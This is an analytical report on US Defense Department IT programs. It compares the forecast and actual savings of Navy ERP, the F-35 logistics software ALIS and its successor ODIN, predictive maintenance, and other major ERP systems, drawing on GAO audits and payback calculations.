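
The replaced systems reportedly cost about $103 million a year to run. At that rate, the Navy could save about $2 billion over 20 years only if it shut them all down on the first day.

Kovack and Lindley give higher yearly figures. By fiscal 2015, the Navy expected $64 million a year in budget savings and $103 million a year in cost avoidance from retired systems. The yearly figures, extended at the 2015 level through 2023, add up to about $2.1 billion. Both methods suggest that retiring old systems could supply roughly a quarter of the $8.6 billion. Some of those savings came from retiring the four pilots, an expense the Navy had created only a few years earlier.

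The remaining $6 billion or so had to come from smaller stocks and more productive staff. The consulting firm Deloitte, working with the Navy, found that the 10 companies had reduced the inventory they needed by 15 to 20 percent. The Navy assumed a reduction equal to only 7.5 percent of its spending on purchases, plus a 2.5 percent cut in the cost of holding stock. LMI, a research institute the Navy hired to check the estimate, considered it reasonable.

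The Navy was cautious in using less than half of the companies' result, but it could still have overestimated how long the saving would last. As with the Army's surplus parts, using up extra stock avoids purchases only once. After that, the yearly savings come only from storage and from parts that would otherwise have gone out of date. Kovack and Lindley do not explain how the Navy spread the 7.5 percent over time.

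Companies had reported staff reductions of 5 to 18 percent, depending on the type of work, and the Navy assumed 5 percent. LMI thought the Navy expected the savings to build up too quickly. They were supposed to reach $265 million a year by fiscal 2015. Divided among the 72,000 users the Navy later reported, that is about $3,700 each, or 74 hours a year at $50 an hour. The Army's forecast for GCSS-Army works out to 73 hours.

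| Fiscal 2004 to 2015, before adjusting for inflation | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cost | 1,616 |
| Benefit from retired systems | 802 |
| Benefit from smaller stocks | 124 |
| Benefit from staff productivity | 1,066 |
| **Total benefits** | **1,992** |

Without the staff savings, the benefits through 2015 would cover 57 percent of the cost. Kovack and Lindley acknowledge that the Navy might not cut staff right away.

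They nevertheless list $49 million in staff savings for fiscal 2010 as "actual" and take it as a sign that the Navy would reduce its workforce. But their source is LMI's 2006 study, which could only have forecast savings for 2010. They mistook a forecast for a result, as would readers who saw only their table.

### Who checked

In 2008, GAO found that the Navy had not tested how the benefits of Navy ERP would change if the program's assumptions were wrong. Program officials said the test was unnecessary because they kept their budget figures and closing dates for old systems up to date. GAO ran its own test, focusing on closing dates, and found that delays in closing 134 old systems would reduce the savings by only $11 million. It concluded that it had no reason to doubt Navy ERP would pay for itself.

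The closing dates were among the easiest assumptions to check, and they affected the safest part of the forecast. GAO's report describes no similar test of the stock and staff savings. Even if the Navy lost two thirds of the forecast $8.6 billion, the system could still cover its life-cycle cost of $2.7 billion, ignoring discounting. According to GAO, the Navy did include an analysis of uncertainty in its next economic analysis, in July 2011.

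Program manager Valerie Carpenter made the Navy's most specific claim about results in CHIPS's *Valerie Carpenter Talks About the Historic Success of Navy ERP* (2014). She said the Navy had saved $280 million in fiscal 2011 and that another $200 million had since been returned to the service. She attributed this to better control of stocks, which let the Navy stop ordering parts it did not need. By then the Navy had shut down 78 supply systems.

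The total of $480 million is about ten times the inventory savings the Navy had expected by then. Its yearly forecasts, dating from 2010, showed no such savings before fiscal 2013 and $48 million by the end of 2014. Perhaps staff found large surpluses as soon as they could see every warehouse, as the Army did with LMP. The program may also have counted savings more generously than its forecasters had. Carpenter said the Navy was spending the money on the fleet and maintenance, and budget records could show whether it was. She did not explain how the total was calculated, and she ran the program she was assessing.

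By a rough calculation from her figures, Navy ERP would nearly have broken even by 2023 without saving any staff time or reducing stocks any further. The $480 million plus the estimated $2.1 billion from retired systems comes to about $2.6 billion, slightly less than the life-cycle cost. Adding the $1 billion spent on the pilots to the cost would leave the system well short of breaking even.

The estimate for retired systems is the weaker of the two because it assumes that the systems closed on schedule. According to GAO, the Navy admitted in December 2020 that it still had too many IT systems and was wasting billions of dollars on them. It started a campaign, Operation Cattle Drive, to get rid of the surplus. The Navy reported potential savings of about $113 million from the first three phases, over fiscal years 2020 to 2029. Some of the retired systems' work moved to a different ERP system,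 the Defense Agencies Initiative, so not all of those savings can be attributed to Navy ERP.

In April 2026 GAO reported that the Navy had changed its plans for closing or merging systems at least 111 times, and that at least 49 of those changes were delays. The Navy had also not fully set up ways to measure seven of its nine targets for fiscal 2025.

The last Navy commands moved to Navy ERP by January 2026. In 2024 the Navy's comptroller, Russell Rumbaugh, said that completing this move would allow the service's first clean audit (Breaking Defense 2024). The Navy has not yet received one. The Marine Corps has received clean audit opinions for three years in a row, partly thanks to the Defense Agencies Initiative.

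The U.S. Navy says its consolidated system is producing "significant cost savings." The period covered by the $8.6 billion forecast ended in September 2023, so the Navy could now compare the forecast with its spending on old systems, parts and staff. It does not appear to have published such a comparison, and the realization rate is unknown.

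## The F-35 logistics system and predictive maintenance

ERP systems record past events, such as orders and finished repairs. The Pentagon has also bought software meant to predict what will break, so that mechanics can act in advance and spend less time on records. These programs are the closest defense precedents for current AI, and some use machine learning. The largest is the F-35 fighter's logistics system.

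### What ALIS promised

Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, has been developing the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) since 2002. It combines more than 65 applications for maintenance, spare parts, training and mission planning. After a flight, maintainers load the aircraft's data into ALIS, which is meant to help them diagnose faults, track how much life each part has left and order replacements. According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), officials expected ALIS to cut costs, keep more jets ready to fly and let squadrons deploy with fewer people and less equipment. The version with everything required for development testing arrived in 2018, nearly eight years late.

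GAO gives no dollar forecast of the savings to compare with the result. The department estimated that ALIS would cost $16.7 billion over its life cycle, about four times as much as the Army's LMP. Keeping the US F-35 fleet running was expected to cost about $1.2 trillion over 66 years, so ALIS would roughly pay for itself if it lowered the rest of that bill by 1.4 percent.

Maurer (2019, *F-35 Aircraft Sustainment*) testified for GAO that the $16.7 billion estimate for ALIS was not fully credible because analysts had not tested its uncertainty or used actual costs. The department replied that its rules did not require the uncertainty test because it did not consider ALIS a major driver of F-35 costs. By 2020 the program office could not tell GAO how much it had spent on ALIS.

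### The work that ALIS created

Many F-35 parts come with an electronic record of their history and remaining life. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS flags the jet as unfit to fly, even when mechanics know the part is sound. In June 2018, one location received 263 spare parts, 213 of them without the required records. Maintainers at all five bases GAO visited kept their own records outside ALIS, partly because they did not trust its data.

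Maurer told Congress that one Air Force unit estimated it lost over 45,000 hours a year to extra tasks and workarounds. That is the work of about 25 full-time staff. Users at one location GAO visited for its 2020 report estimated 5,000 to 10,000 hours, but only for tracking data by hand. Another Air Force location had 20 people working full time as "ALIS Expeditors", who followed up problems with the system and pressed the contractor to fix them. These were not official posts, so the squadrons had to take people from other work.

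The units estimated these hours themselves, and GAO does not give the units' sizes, so the figures cannot be scaled up to the whole fleet. The estimates also leave out any hours that ALIS saved. Users at all five bases said ALIS ran faster than it had five years earlier, but users at one base said looking up parts still took longer than in older logistics systems.

An invented squadron that handles 3,000 parts a year shows how a tool can speed up a task and still add work.

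| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Recording every part by hand, at 30 minutes each | 1,500 |
| Recording every part in the new system, at 5 minutes each | 250 |
| **Forecast saving** | **1,250** |
| Correcting the one record in five that is wrong, at 4 hours each | 2,400 |
| **Actual result** | **1,150 more than by hand** |

The system saves 25 minutes on each part, and each bad record adds 240 minutes of work, so the squadron breaks even when about 10 percent of the records are bad. If staff stop trusting the system and spend 10 minutes checking every record, the break-even rate falls to about 6 percent. The time people spend checking the output of generative AI reduces its savings in the same way.

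Bad records also kept aircraft on the ground. Estimates of the loss at individual bases ranged from 0.5 to 9 percent of possible flight hours. Nobody could give a figure for the fleet, because the program classed these groundings as supply or maintenance problems. GAO recommended in 2014 that the department measure how well ALIS performed. The department agreed but still had no such measures in 2020.

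### The slow change to ODIN

In January 2020 the department announced that it would replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), which the government would own. ASDNews' *Defense Department Improves 'Ready for Issue' Rate for F-35* (2020) quotes Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, as saying that the whole fleet would have the first part of ODIN by the end of 2021.

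The F-35 program was still replacing ALIS with ODIN in fiscal year 2025. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* recommends that the program fix security flaws in ALIS before moving the ALIS software to ODIN, so at least part of ODIN will be the old software.

According to the status notes on GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), the department showed in April 2026 that it had begun to measure ODIN's performance, including how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks. GAO had first asked for such measures almost 12 years earlier. The department can use them to tell whether later versions improve, but not to determine how many hours of work ALIS added or saved in its first decade.

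Maintenance records still lack some useful data. When an F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically, and DOT&E reports that pilots often fail to mention them afterwards. A model trained on these records cannot learn to predict faults that are missing from them.

According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 percent between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, while the cost of supporting them rose. Officials wanted ALIS to do the opposite, but the software is only one possible cause. GAO also points to a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors. The jets might have done even worse with an older logistics system, but nobody has the data to tell.

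### Predictive maintenance after 20 years

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part when data suggests that it will soon fail, rather than after it breaks or at fixed intervals. Changing a truck's tires every 30,000 miles, for example, throws away some good ones, and waiting for a blowout can damage the truck. Sensors and past records could show when each tire needs changing.

The Defense Department spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapons. It first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002 and issued a formal instruction in 2007. Officials expected this to cut costs and the time weapons spend in the workshop, but GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) gives no dollar forecast for the department as a whole. It cites industry results, including savings of $2,000 to $12,500 per truck per year.

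Most of the services' progress came in the few years before GAO's report. By mid-2022 they had got this far:

| Service | Use of predictive maintenance |
|---|---|
| Army | Sensors on all Apache and Black Hawk helicopters and at least 65 percent of Chinooks; pilot projects on ground vehicles |
| Marine Corps | Pilot project that began with 20 vehicles, with plans for up to 300; aircraft shared with the Navy's program |
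| Navy | In use on some aircraft, including H-1 helicopters and F/A-18 fighters; one destroyer had tested alerts with its crew |
| Air Force | A small number of components on aircraft such as the KC-135 tanker |

An inspector general's audit that year found that the services did not regularly use forecasts to decide when to replace parts. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog* summarized the audit as finding that no weapon system had full predictive maintenance after two decades of policy.

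### From a correct alert to a saving

A correct prediction saves money only if a replacement part is in stock. The Air Force chose KC-135 components for predictive maintenance partly because it seemed to have enough spares, but three years later it had run out. Replacing parts early raises demand at first, and the supply system is not designed for it. Units normally have to hand in a broken part to get a new one, so the Air Force and Navy had to arrange exceptions for parts that still worked.

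A mechanic also has to act on the alert. When the Navy first tried predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the alerts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. After the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, the crew responded more often.

When maintainers act on a false alarm, they replace a part that still works. The Pentagon's testing office found, in a report quoted by Gizmodo, that new F-35 software and hardware tend to produce new false alarms, and that the filters meant to remove them lag behind.

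An invented example illustrates the effect of these steps. In a fleet of aircraft, 100 fuel pumps will fail this year. Each failure costs $50,000, including emergency shipping and damage to other parts, and replacing a pump in advance costs $20,000. A model flags 80 of the 100 failing pumps and 40 sound ones.

| Step | Saving left |
|---|---|
| All 80 correct alerts lead to early replacement | $2.4 million |
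| Only three in four have a spare pump in stock, leaving 60 | $1.8 million |
| Mechanics act on two in three of those, leaving 40 | $1.2 million |
| Mechanics also replace 20 sound pumps, at $20,000 each | $0.8 million |
| Sensors and data analysis cost $600,000 a year | $0.2 million |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but the fleet keeps only 8 percent of the saving in the first row. The loss on working pumps may be smaller in practice, because a depot can test them and send them back.

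Acting on alerts pays, on average, only if

share of alerts that are correct > cost of early replacement ÷ cost of a failure

For these pumps the threshold is 40 percent, and the model's alerts are correct 67 percent of the time. If a failure cost only $22,000, the threshold would be 91 percent, and acting on the alerts would lose money. Predictive maintenance therefore suits parts whose failure is very expensive or dangerous, such as a helicopter's gearbox.

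### What the services reported

The largest reported benefits do come from aircraft.

| System | Reported benefit | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million | Six years |
| About 400 Navy F/A-18 and related jets | $110 million | Since 2019 |
| H-1 helicopters | $100 million | Five years |
| Chinook helicopters | $24 million | Not given |
| About 2,500 Army wheeled vehicles | $24 million | Six years |
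| Ten B-1 bombers | $5 million | Two years |
| Eight C-5 cargo aircraft | $1.2 million | Under two years |

These figures total about $479 million over several years, or roughly half a percent of what the department spends on weapons maintenance in one year. Nearly all of it is cost avoidance. The services calculated the figures themselves, and GAO did not report testing them.

The Army vehicles' benefit works out to about $1,600 per vehicle per year, below the lowest figure for commercial trucks. Military trucks probably cover fewer miles, so a forecast based on the commercial figures would have been too high.

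Very little of the Black Hawk benefit can come from labor. The Army said it had moved 5,324 maintenance hours to more important work, which at $50 an hour would be worth about $266,000, or 0.1 percent of the $215 million. The rest presumably comes from parts and avoided failures. The Army also reported that its spending on Black Hawk parts fell by 16 percent. Budget records could confirm that, but a fair comparison would also have to account for hours flown.

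On one Apache, sensors detected a fault in the nose gearbox, which might have failed within hours. An Army commander said the warning may have saved the aircraft and two lives. Saving them would justify many false alarms, but nobody can prove the gearbox would have failed in flight.

The Navy's evidence on its fighters is stronger because it counted events before and after it began using a predictive tool in 2019. Cases in which pilots had problems such as a lack of oxygen rose from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in 2017. The Navy reported that they fell by about 80 percent after it began using the tool, although other changes in those years may have contributed.

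The services generally had no way to separate the effect of predictive maintenance from that of other factors. Army aviation officials said they could attest to the benefits but lacked the data to demonstrate cause and effect. Only the Navy set specific measures. For the F/A-18, it aimed to cut the share of maintenance done after a breakdown from 40 percent in fiscal 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. Even if the Navy met that target, it would still have to calculate how much money the change had saved.

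In 2026, Air Force officials told GAO that unplanned work was becoming more common at the depots that overhaul aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays*. Some of that work is repairing corrosion and cracks that mechanics find only after an aircraft arrives. The Air Force had applied predictive maintenance to only a few components, so the reported increase is not a test of it.

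Where predictive maintenance did free many hours, the Army chose not to turn them into a budget saving. In 2018 an Army transport company in Hawaii used predictive methods to adjust routine tasks such as oil changes and saved 6,100 hours in a year, the work of about three full-time mechanics. The services set the number of maintenance posts partly by the hours of work recorded, so the company could have lost mechanics. The Army exempted it from such a cut so that the mechanics could work on other needs, which also removed a reason for them to resist the new methods. The Navy was drafting a similar rule for aircraft mechanics, but officials acknowledged that such exemptions were not a permanent solution.

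## Cost growth, delay and payback across the defense ERP programs

Auditors tend to examine programs that are already in trouble, so the cases above could be worse than most. GAO gathered figures on the whole group of major ERP programs twice, for the end of 2009 and the end of 2011. The group consisted of the nine unfinished systems that the department itself called essential to transforming its business operations, with the personnel and pay systems of the Army, Navy and Air Force counted as one.

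In the first round, GAO found that six of the nine programs were 2 to 12 years late and that five had cost increases of $530 million to $2.4 billion. Two years later, the other three had also fallen behind schedule. The table compares each program's first estimates with the latest ones that GAO reported for December 2011.

| Program | First cost estimate | Latest cost estimate | First completion date | Latest completion date | Yearly cost of systems replaced |
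|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army general ledger (GFEBS) | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | FY 2011 | July 2012 | $58 million |
| GCSS-Army | $3.9 billion | $4.2 billion | FY 2015 | FY 2017 | $92 million |
| LMP | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion | FY 2005 | October 2010 | $25 million |
| Navy ERP | $1.9 billion | $2.7 billion | FY 2011 | August 2013 | $103 million |
| Marine Corps logistics (GCSS-MC) | $126 million | $1.1 billion | November 2009 | Not set | $4.5 million |
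| Air Force accounting (DEAMS) | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion | FY 2014 | FY 2016 | $56 million |
| Air Force logistics (ECSS) | $3.0 billion | $5.2 billion | FY 2012 | September 2017 | $325 million |
| Defense Agencies Initiative (DAI) | $209 million | Not set | FY 2012 | September 2016 | $35 million |
| Personnel and pay | $577 million | At least $3.3 billion | FY 2006 | FY 2017 or later | At least $159 million |

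The department supplied these figures, and GAO did not validate them. For the eight programs with two cost estimates, the total rose from $14.6 billion to $23.7 billion, and the median program's estimate grew by about half. Part of the increase arises because LMP's later estimate covers an extra stage. But the latest figures for the Marine Corps system and the Air Force accounting system cover only the first stage, so their full cost would be higher. The Air Force system's estimate fell from $2.0 billion in 2009 to $1.6 billion because the later figure covers less of the program.

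A system that officials expect to save $2 for each $1 spent will save only $1.33 per dollar if its cost rises by half. Delay also adds cost because the department keeps paying for the old systems. That added cost comes to about $2.5 billion for the seven programs that had a latest date, other than personnel and the Marine Corps, if each program's delay is multiplied by the yearly cost of the systems it was replacing. ECSS accounts for about two thirds of the total. The true loss was smaller because a late system also postpones its own running costs.

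In 2010 GAO found that none of the four programs it examined had a schedule that tied all its work together, and that three had not properly tested how their cost estimates would change if their assumptions were wrong. Dates set later could still be reliable, as when GCSS-Army finished in November 2017, about two months after the date set in 2011.

GAO left one large ERP system out of both surveys because it was already complete. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the military services, had finished its Enterprise Business System in July 2007. Without it, the surveyed programs' record looks somewhat worse than the department's full record.

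### The program that kept to its cost and the one that did not

The Army's general ledger, the central record of its accounts, was the only program whose cost estimate did not rise, and in 2009 the estimate fell by $17 million. But the number of users the Army expected also fell, from 79,000 to at most 70,000, and the program's completion date slipped to July 2012. In December 2009 the Army's test command reported that installations were certifying their year-end accounts with notes about inaccurate or missing data. Some staff were still using workarounds from the old systems.

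It is also unclear whether the ledger stayed within its estimated cost. The inspector general put its life-cycle cost at $2.4 billion in 2011, a billion dollars more than the estimate the program office gave GAO. The two figures may cover different years or different offices' spending.

The estimated cost of the Marine Corps system, GCSS-MC, grew fastest. It was $934 million by the end of 2009 and $1.1 billion two years later. Officials blamed new logistics policies, which added requirements, and the difficulty of making the system work for units in the field. The Army had kept GCSS-Army within budget partly by installing it without the ability to work offline, so a stable estimate can mean that a program delivered less.

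GCSS-MC could never have paid for itself by replacing old systems. The four systems it was meant to replace cost $4.5 million a year to run, so even the program's first cost estimate, $126 million, equaled 28 years of their running costs.

### A payback of 168 years

Strassmann (2012), in *How Efficient Is the Management of Defense Enterprise Systems?*, applied the same test to the whole group. Paul Strassmann, then a professor at George Mason University, had overseen Corporate Information Management at the Pentagon in the early 1990s. He used GAO's 2011 figures and reported payback periods of up to 168 years. His article does not set out the method, but a simple division reproduces the result:

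Payback period = life-cycle cost ÷ yearly cost of the systems replaced

For LMP, the payback period is $4.2 billion ÷ $25 million a year = 168 years. Dividing the same cost by LMP's 20,235 users gives his other figure, $207,561 per user.

GCSS-MC has a longer payback than LMP, however, at about 244 years by the same division. Strassmann's total for the old systems, $890 million a year, is also $32.5 million more than the sum of GAO's figures. Entering GCSS-MC's 37 interfaces in place of its $4.5 million would produce that difference, so a copying error may explain both discrepancies.

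Four of the ten systems have calculated payback periods of 16 years or less: ECSS at 16, the Air Force personnel system at 14, the Army's at 9 and DAI at 6. The department's major business systems were 16 years old on average in 2025, so Strassmann's conclusion that the payback period exceeded the life of the technology "in every case" goes too far. The figures for the Army's personnel system and DAI are probably too low, though, because the first rests on an estimate for one stage and the second on an outdated estimate.

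Strassmann's calculation is harsh in one respect, since it counts only the old systems' running costs as a benefit. These made up about 8 percent of the savings the Army forecast for GCSS-Army in 2012 and about a third of those the Navy forecast for its ERP system. If GCSS-Army delivered all of its forecast $11.8 billion in savings, it would repay its cost almost three times by 2027. But nobody has confirmed most of the savings that Strassmann left out. His figure is best read as the payback if inventories don't shrink and saved staff time doesn't reduce spending.

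In other ways the calculation understates the payback time. It treats life-cycle cost as a single payment, although a system that needed 168 years to pay for itself would cost money to run throughout. The Army planned to spend $642 million developing its ledger and $694 million operating it through fiscal 2022. If nearly all the operating money fell in the 11 years after the planned completion, the ledger would cost about $63 million a year to run, compared with $58 million for the systems it replaced, so it would never pay for itself by retiring them. Strassmann also pointed out that the cost estimates leave out the pay of staff while they train.

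The yearly cost of the old systems is uncertain. In 2009 the department told GAO that GCSS-Army would replace seven systems costing $63 million a year. Two years later it said GCSS-Army would replace five systems costing $92 million a year. The payback period fell from 62 years to 46, even though GCSS-Army had become more expensive.

Much of the benefit that Strassmann did count did not arrive on time. Two Air Force programs, ECSS and a personnel system, accounted for just over half of the old systems' running costs. The department canceled ECSS in 2012, and the personnel system was still not operational in 2025.

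The department's best objection is that it also bought these systems to make its accounts auditable. Officials told GAO that the systems were critical to having accounts ready to audit by a legal deadline of September 30, 2017. A payback calculation leaves out the value of a clean audit, but the department has yet to obtain one. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances*, reported that the department had failed again in November, although an official said that most of its units had passed for the first time. According to GAO, the law now requires a clean opinion by the end of 2028.

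The objection is weakest for GCSS-MC, the system with the longest payback. Program officials told GAO that it was not the Marine Corps' official financial system and did not control financial transactions, though its stock records may still help auditors.

### What the new systems cost to run

Later budgets provide a more direct test of whether retiring old systems saved money. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) lists the department's actual and planned spending on its major business systems for fiscal years 2023 to 2025. The list includes six ERP systems from the earlier surveys that were in use. The table below compares them with the systems they were meant to replace. The Air Force and Navy personnel systems are also on the list, but neither was operational yet.

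| System | Old systems, yearly cost reported in 2011 ($ million) | New system, average yearly cost, FY 2023–2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Army general ledger | 58 | 94 |
| GCSS-Army | 92 | 166 |
| Navy ERP | 103 | 540 |
| GCSS-MC | 4.5 | 111 |
| Air Force accounting | 56 | 154 |
| DAI | 35 | 119 |
| **Total** | **349** | **1,184** |

The new systems cost more than three times as much as the old ones, before adjusting for inflation and development spending. Consumer prices rose about 40 percent between 2011 and 2024, which would raise the cost of the old systems to about $490 million a year. The new systems' budgets also include development. Across all 24 programs GAO assessed, 69 percent of the money was for operating and maintaining systems. If the same share applies here, operating and maintaining the new systems costs about $820 million a year, still about two thirds more than the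 inflation-adjusted cost of the old ones.

The new systems also do more work. The Navy has moved more commands onto its ERP system and is modernizing it, and DAI has added customers. Some old systems might have become much more expensive to maintain as they aged, and the 2011 figures may have missed part of their cost. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that replacing the old systems lowered the department's IT bill. Any net saving would have to come from smaller inventories, less staff time or better decisions.

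### Personnel systems

The department has canceled two personnel systems meant to replace many older ones. One was the Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System, which was supposed to combine the pay and personnel records of all the military services by 2006 for $577 million. The department canceled it in 2010, after spending more than $1 billion by Strassmann's account, and left each service to build its own system.

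At the end of 2011, the Air Force was the only service promising to finish early, having moved its date from April 2018 to fiscal 2016. But in 2025 officials said the cost of its system had risen by $682 million since January 2023, and they had not settled when it would begin handling payroll. The Navy's system was not yet operational either. The Army's is in use, but the department planned to spend $745 million on it in fiscal years 2024 to 2026. In 2011 the Army had expected the first stage to cost $344 million over its whole life.

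The other canceled system was the Defense Civilian Human Resources Management System, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended in March 2025. He said it was supposed to take one year and cost $36 million but was $280 million over budget. Canceling it avoided further spending on the new system, but the department still has to pay for the old ones it uses to manage its civilian staff.

### Cost and schedule since 2023

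GAO's 2025 assessment covered 24 major business programs, on which the department planned to spend $10.9 billion over three years. Since January 2023, 12 of them had reported cost increases, with a median of $173.5 million, and seven had reported delays, with a median of 15 months. The 2024 edition covered 21 programs, of which 13 had reported cost increases, with a median of $163.3 million, and seven had reported delays, with a median of 24 months.

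These results are not comparable with those from 2010. The 2010 survey measured each program against its first estimate, which could be many years old, whereas the 2025 assessment counts changes over about two years. Costs rose in half of the programs during that period, and the count excludes earlier increases.

The largest increase, $815.5 million, was in the Maintenance Repair and Overhaul program. Officials attributed it to extra requirements, an effort to recover lost time, and more customization of the software. Under department rules, managers are supposed to keep such customization to a minimum, as the Air Force had promised to do with ECSS.

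A program's cost can rise because more organizations use it, rather than because of bad management. DAI's cost rose by $333 million, more than the first estimate for the entire system, and its schedule slipped by four years. Officials said this was because more organizations were adopting the system and needed support. The Navy's maintenance program reported a $340 million decrease in costs, but this was not a saving, because the Navy had moved the money to other priorities.

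GAO's next report on the department's major business systems came out in September 2026 and dealt mainly with fraud. *Fraud Risks in Defense IT Systems Are Costing Taxpayers Billions*, a summary of that report, gives the planned cost of 18 systems as $10.3 billion for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. Navy ERP's share was $1.98 billion, up from $1.62 billion in the previous three-year period. The summary does not count overruns or delays.

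### Why the record contains so few savings

The surveys show that the cost growth and delay in the earlier cases were typical, but they cannot show whether the savings shortfalls were too. For its 2012 report, GAO asked each program for 14 kinds of information, including its costs, dates, users and interfaces, but did not ask for the savings achieved. The closest item was the yearly cost of the old systems to be replaced, which is a forecast of what the department could stop spending.

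The current reporting rules have the same gap, since a program can follow them without reporting any savings. A program already in operation must publish at least five performance measures on the Federal IT Dashboard, a government website. One must cover customer satisfaction, three must cover business results, and the fifth can be of any kind. Financial measures, which compare the system's performance with a cost baseline, are optional.

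Five of the 19 programs that had to report did not meet even these requirements in 2025. Two lacked data for one business measure, one lacked customer satisfaction data, and two reported results for only four measures. One of those two was the department's health records program, its most expensive business system. Officials in the chief information officer's office said some measures are updated only once a year, which can leave gaps.

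That could explain a gap in a single year, but GAO had reported the same problem in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2024 officials said they had added checks that should make the next year's data complete. They fixed only part of the problem, and by March 2025 the office was planning more frequent updates.

Another reason is that the department lacked a comprehensive set of measures of success for its ERP systems, as GAO found in 2010. GAO suggested that a logistics system might be judged by how much it reduced inventory, and an accounting system by how much the department paid in late-payment penalties. Both could be converted to dollars. Congress had made the chief management officers responsible for defining and measuring success, but separate program offices ran the systems.

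The programs that do report choose their own measures, so their scores are hard to compare. In 2025 the 19 programs met 72 of their 110 targets. The Defense Logistics Agency's system met all five of its targets, and the Army's general ledger met none of its five.

A program office can take costs and delivery dates from its own contracts and schedules. To report savings, it would need a baseline, along with staffing, inventory and budget records from other offices. The evidence it gathered could also weaken its case for funding.

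## Which features went with overoptimistic forecasts

Program offices had little reason to measure their savings, and only one of the large forecasts described so far has a known result. The table compares eight forecasts with the later evidence. It omits the F-35's logistics software and predictive maintenance because the department published no overall dollar forecast for either. LMP appears twice because the Army made a separate forecast for its second stage.

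| Program | Forecast | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIM | $2.2 billion net, fiscal 1991–95 | Budgets cut in advance; nobody tracked savings | Unknown |
| SPS | $1.8 billion in benefits (1997 update) | Estimate cut to $1.4 billion; at most 14 old systems to be replaced instead of 76 | Forecast contradicted; actual savings unknown |
| Defense Travel System | $56.4 million a year net, fiscal 2009–16 | Fee savings below forecast in the region GAO checked; Navy and Air Force planned no staff cuts | Partly contradicted; total unknown |
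| LMP, first stage | $750 million by fiscal 2012 | About $154 million reported by 2013; $6 billion announced in 2016 without a published calculation | Unknown |
| LMP, second stage | $1.37 billion, fiscal 2015–26 | Delivered on time; no published total | Unknown |
| GCSS-Army | $11.8 billion through fiscal 2027 | Delivered; faster reports, but no total | Unknown |
| ECSS | $12.3 billion | Canceled after $1.1 billion in spending | Contradicted; savings were zero |
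| Navy ERP | $8.6 billion, fiscal 2004–23 | Delivered; program manager reported $480 million from better stock control | Unknown |

Nobody has confirmed the savings from any of the eight programs, so they can't be ranked by how much they saved, but they can be roughly divided into two groups. In five of them (CIM, SPS, the Defense Travel System, ECSS and the first stage of LMP), the system never arrived, or later evidence undercut the forecast or supported only a small part of it. The second stage of LMP, GCSS-Army and Navy ERP went better. The services delivered roughly what they had planned, and nobody has since shown a large part of the forecast to be wrong, though these three may still have saved little.

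The next table codes each program on eight features, starting with those that best separate the two groups. The five weaker programs come first. A question mark means the published evidence does not settle the matter, and "sponsor" means the program office or the organization buying the system.

| Feature | CIM | SPS | Travel | LMP 1 | ECSS | LMP 2 | GCSS-Army | Navy ERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
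| Old systems kept running | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Partly |
| Software fitted to old ways of working | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly | Yes | ? | Partly | No |
| No baseline before deployment | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Scale far beyond precedent | ? | ? | ? | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Key assumption from another organization | No | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | Yes |
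| Estimate made by the sponsor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most benefits over five years away | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff time with no matching budget cut | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | No | Yes | Yes |

### Old systems that stayed on

In all five weaker programs, the department kept paying for at least some systems or projects that the forecast had assumed would end. The forecast is then too optimistic because the department pays to run both the old systems and the new one. Among the better programs, GCSS-Army replaced its old systems and about 40,000 local databases, according to GAO. The Navy closed many systems but was late closing others.

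Old systems stay in use partly because they keep changing. After LMP had begun, the Army modified one of the systems LMP was meant to replace so that it could manage parts that the Army owns but another agency buys. GAO reported that in 2005 the Army left this function out of LMP's first stage, partly to save time and money. A forecast based on a fixed list of systems to close will miss such additions.

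Continued use of the old systems separates the groups best partly because any delay in a program keeps those systems running longer. On the day of the forecast, an analyst could have looked only for warning signs, such as a missing list of closing dates or a program office with no power to close the old systems. The travel program had no such power, while the Navy had closing dates for 138 systems.

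### Software fitted to the old work

Forecasts overstate benefits and understate costs when programs write custom code to preserve old ways of working, as ECSS and SPS did. CIM did something similar by choosing existing software before analyzing the work. GAO warned that this risked "locking DOD into existing, perhaps inefficient ways of doing business" and losing most of the initiative's $36 billion in potential savings.

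Officials often knew what needed to change but lacked the authority to insist on it. *Assessment of DoD Enterprise Resource Planning Business Systems* (Ketrick, Bailey and colleagues, 2011), a study Congress requested from the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that the executive in charge of an ERP program usually ranked no higher than the heads of the offices that had to change how they worked, so those heads could hold out for the software they wanted. Companies usually give the job to a chief operating officer, and the study recommended that each service appoint a sponsor of comparable standing.

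The better programs also customized their software, and the Army later wanted to remove years of custom changes from GCSS-Army. But Bliss judged that the Navy had differed from the Air Force in almost every respect that caused ECSS to fail, including how well it understood its own procedures.

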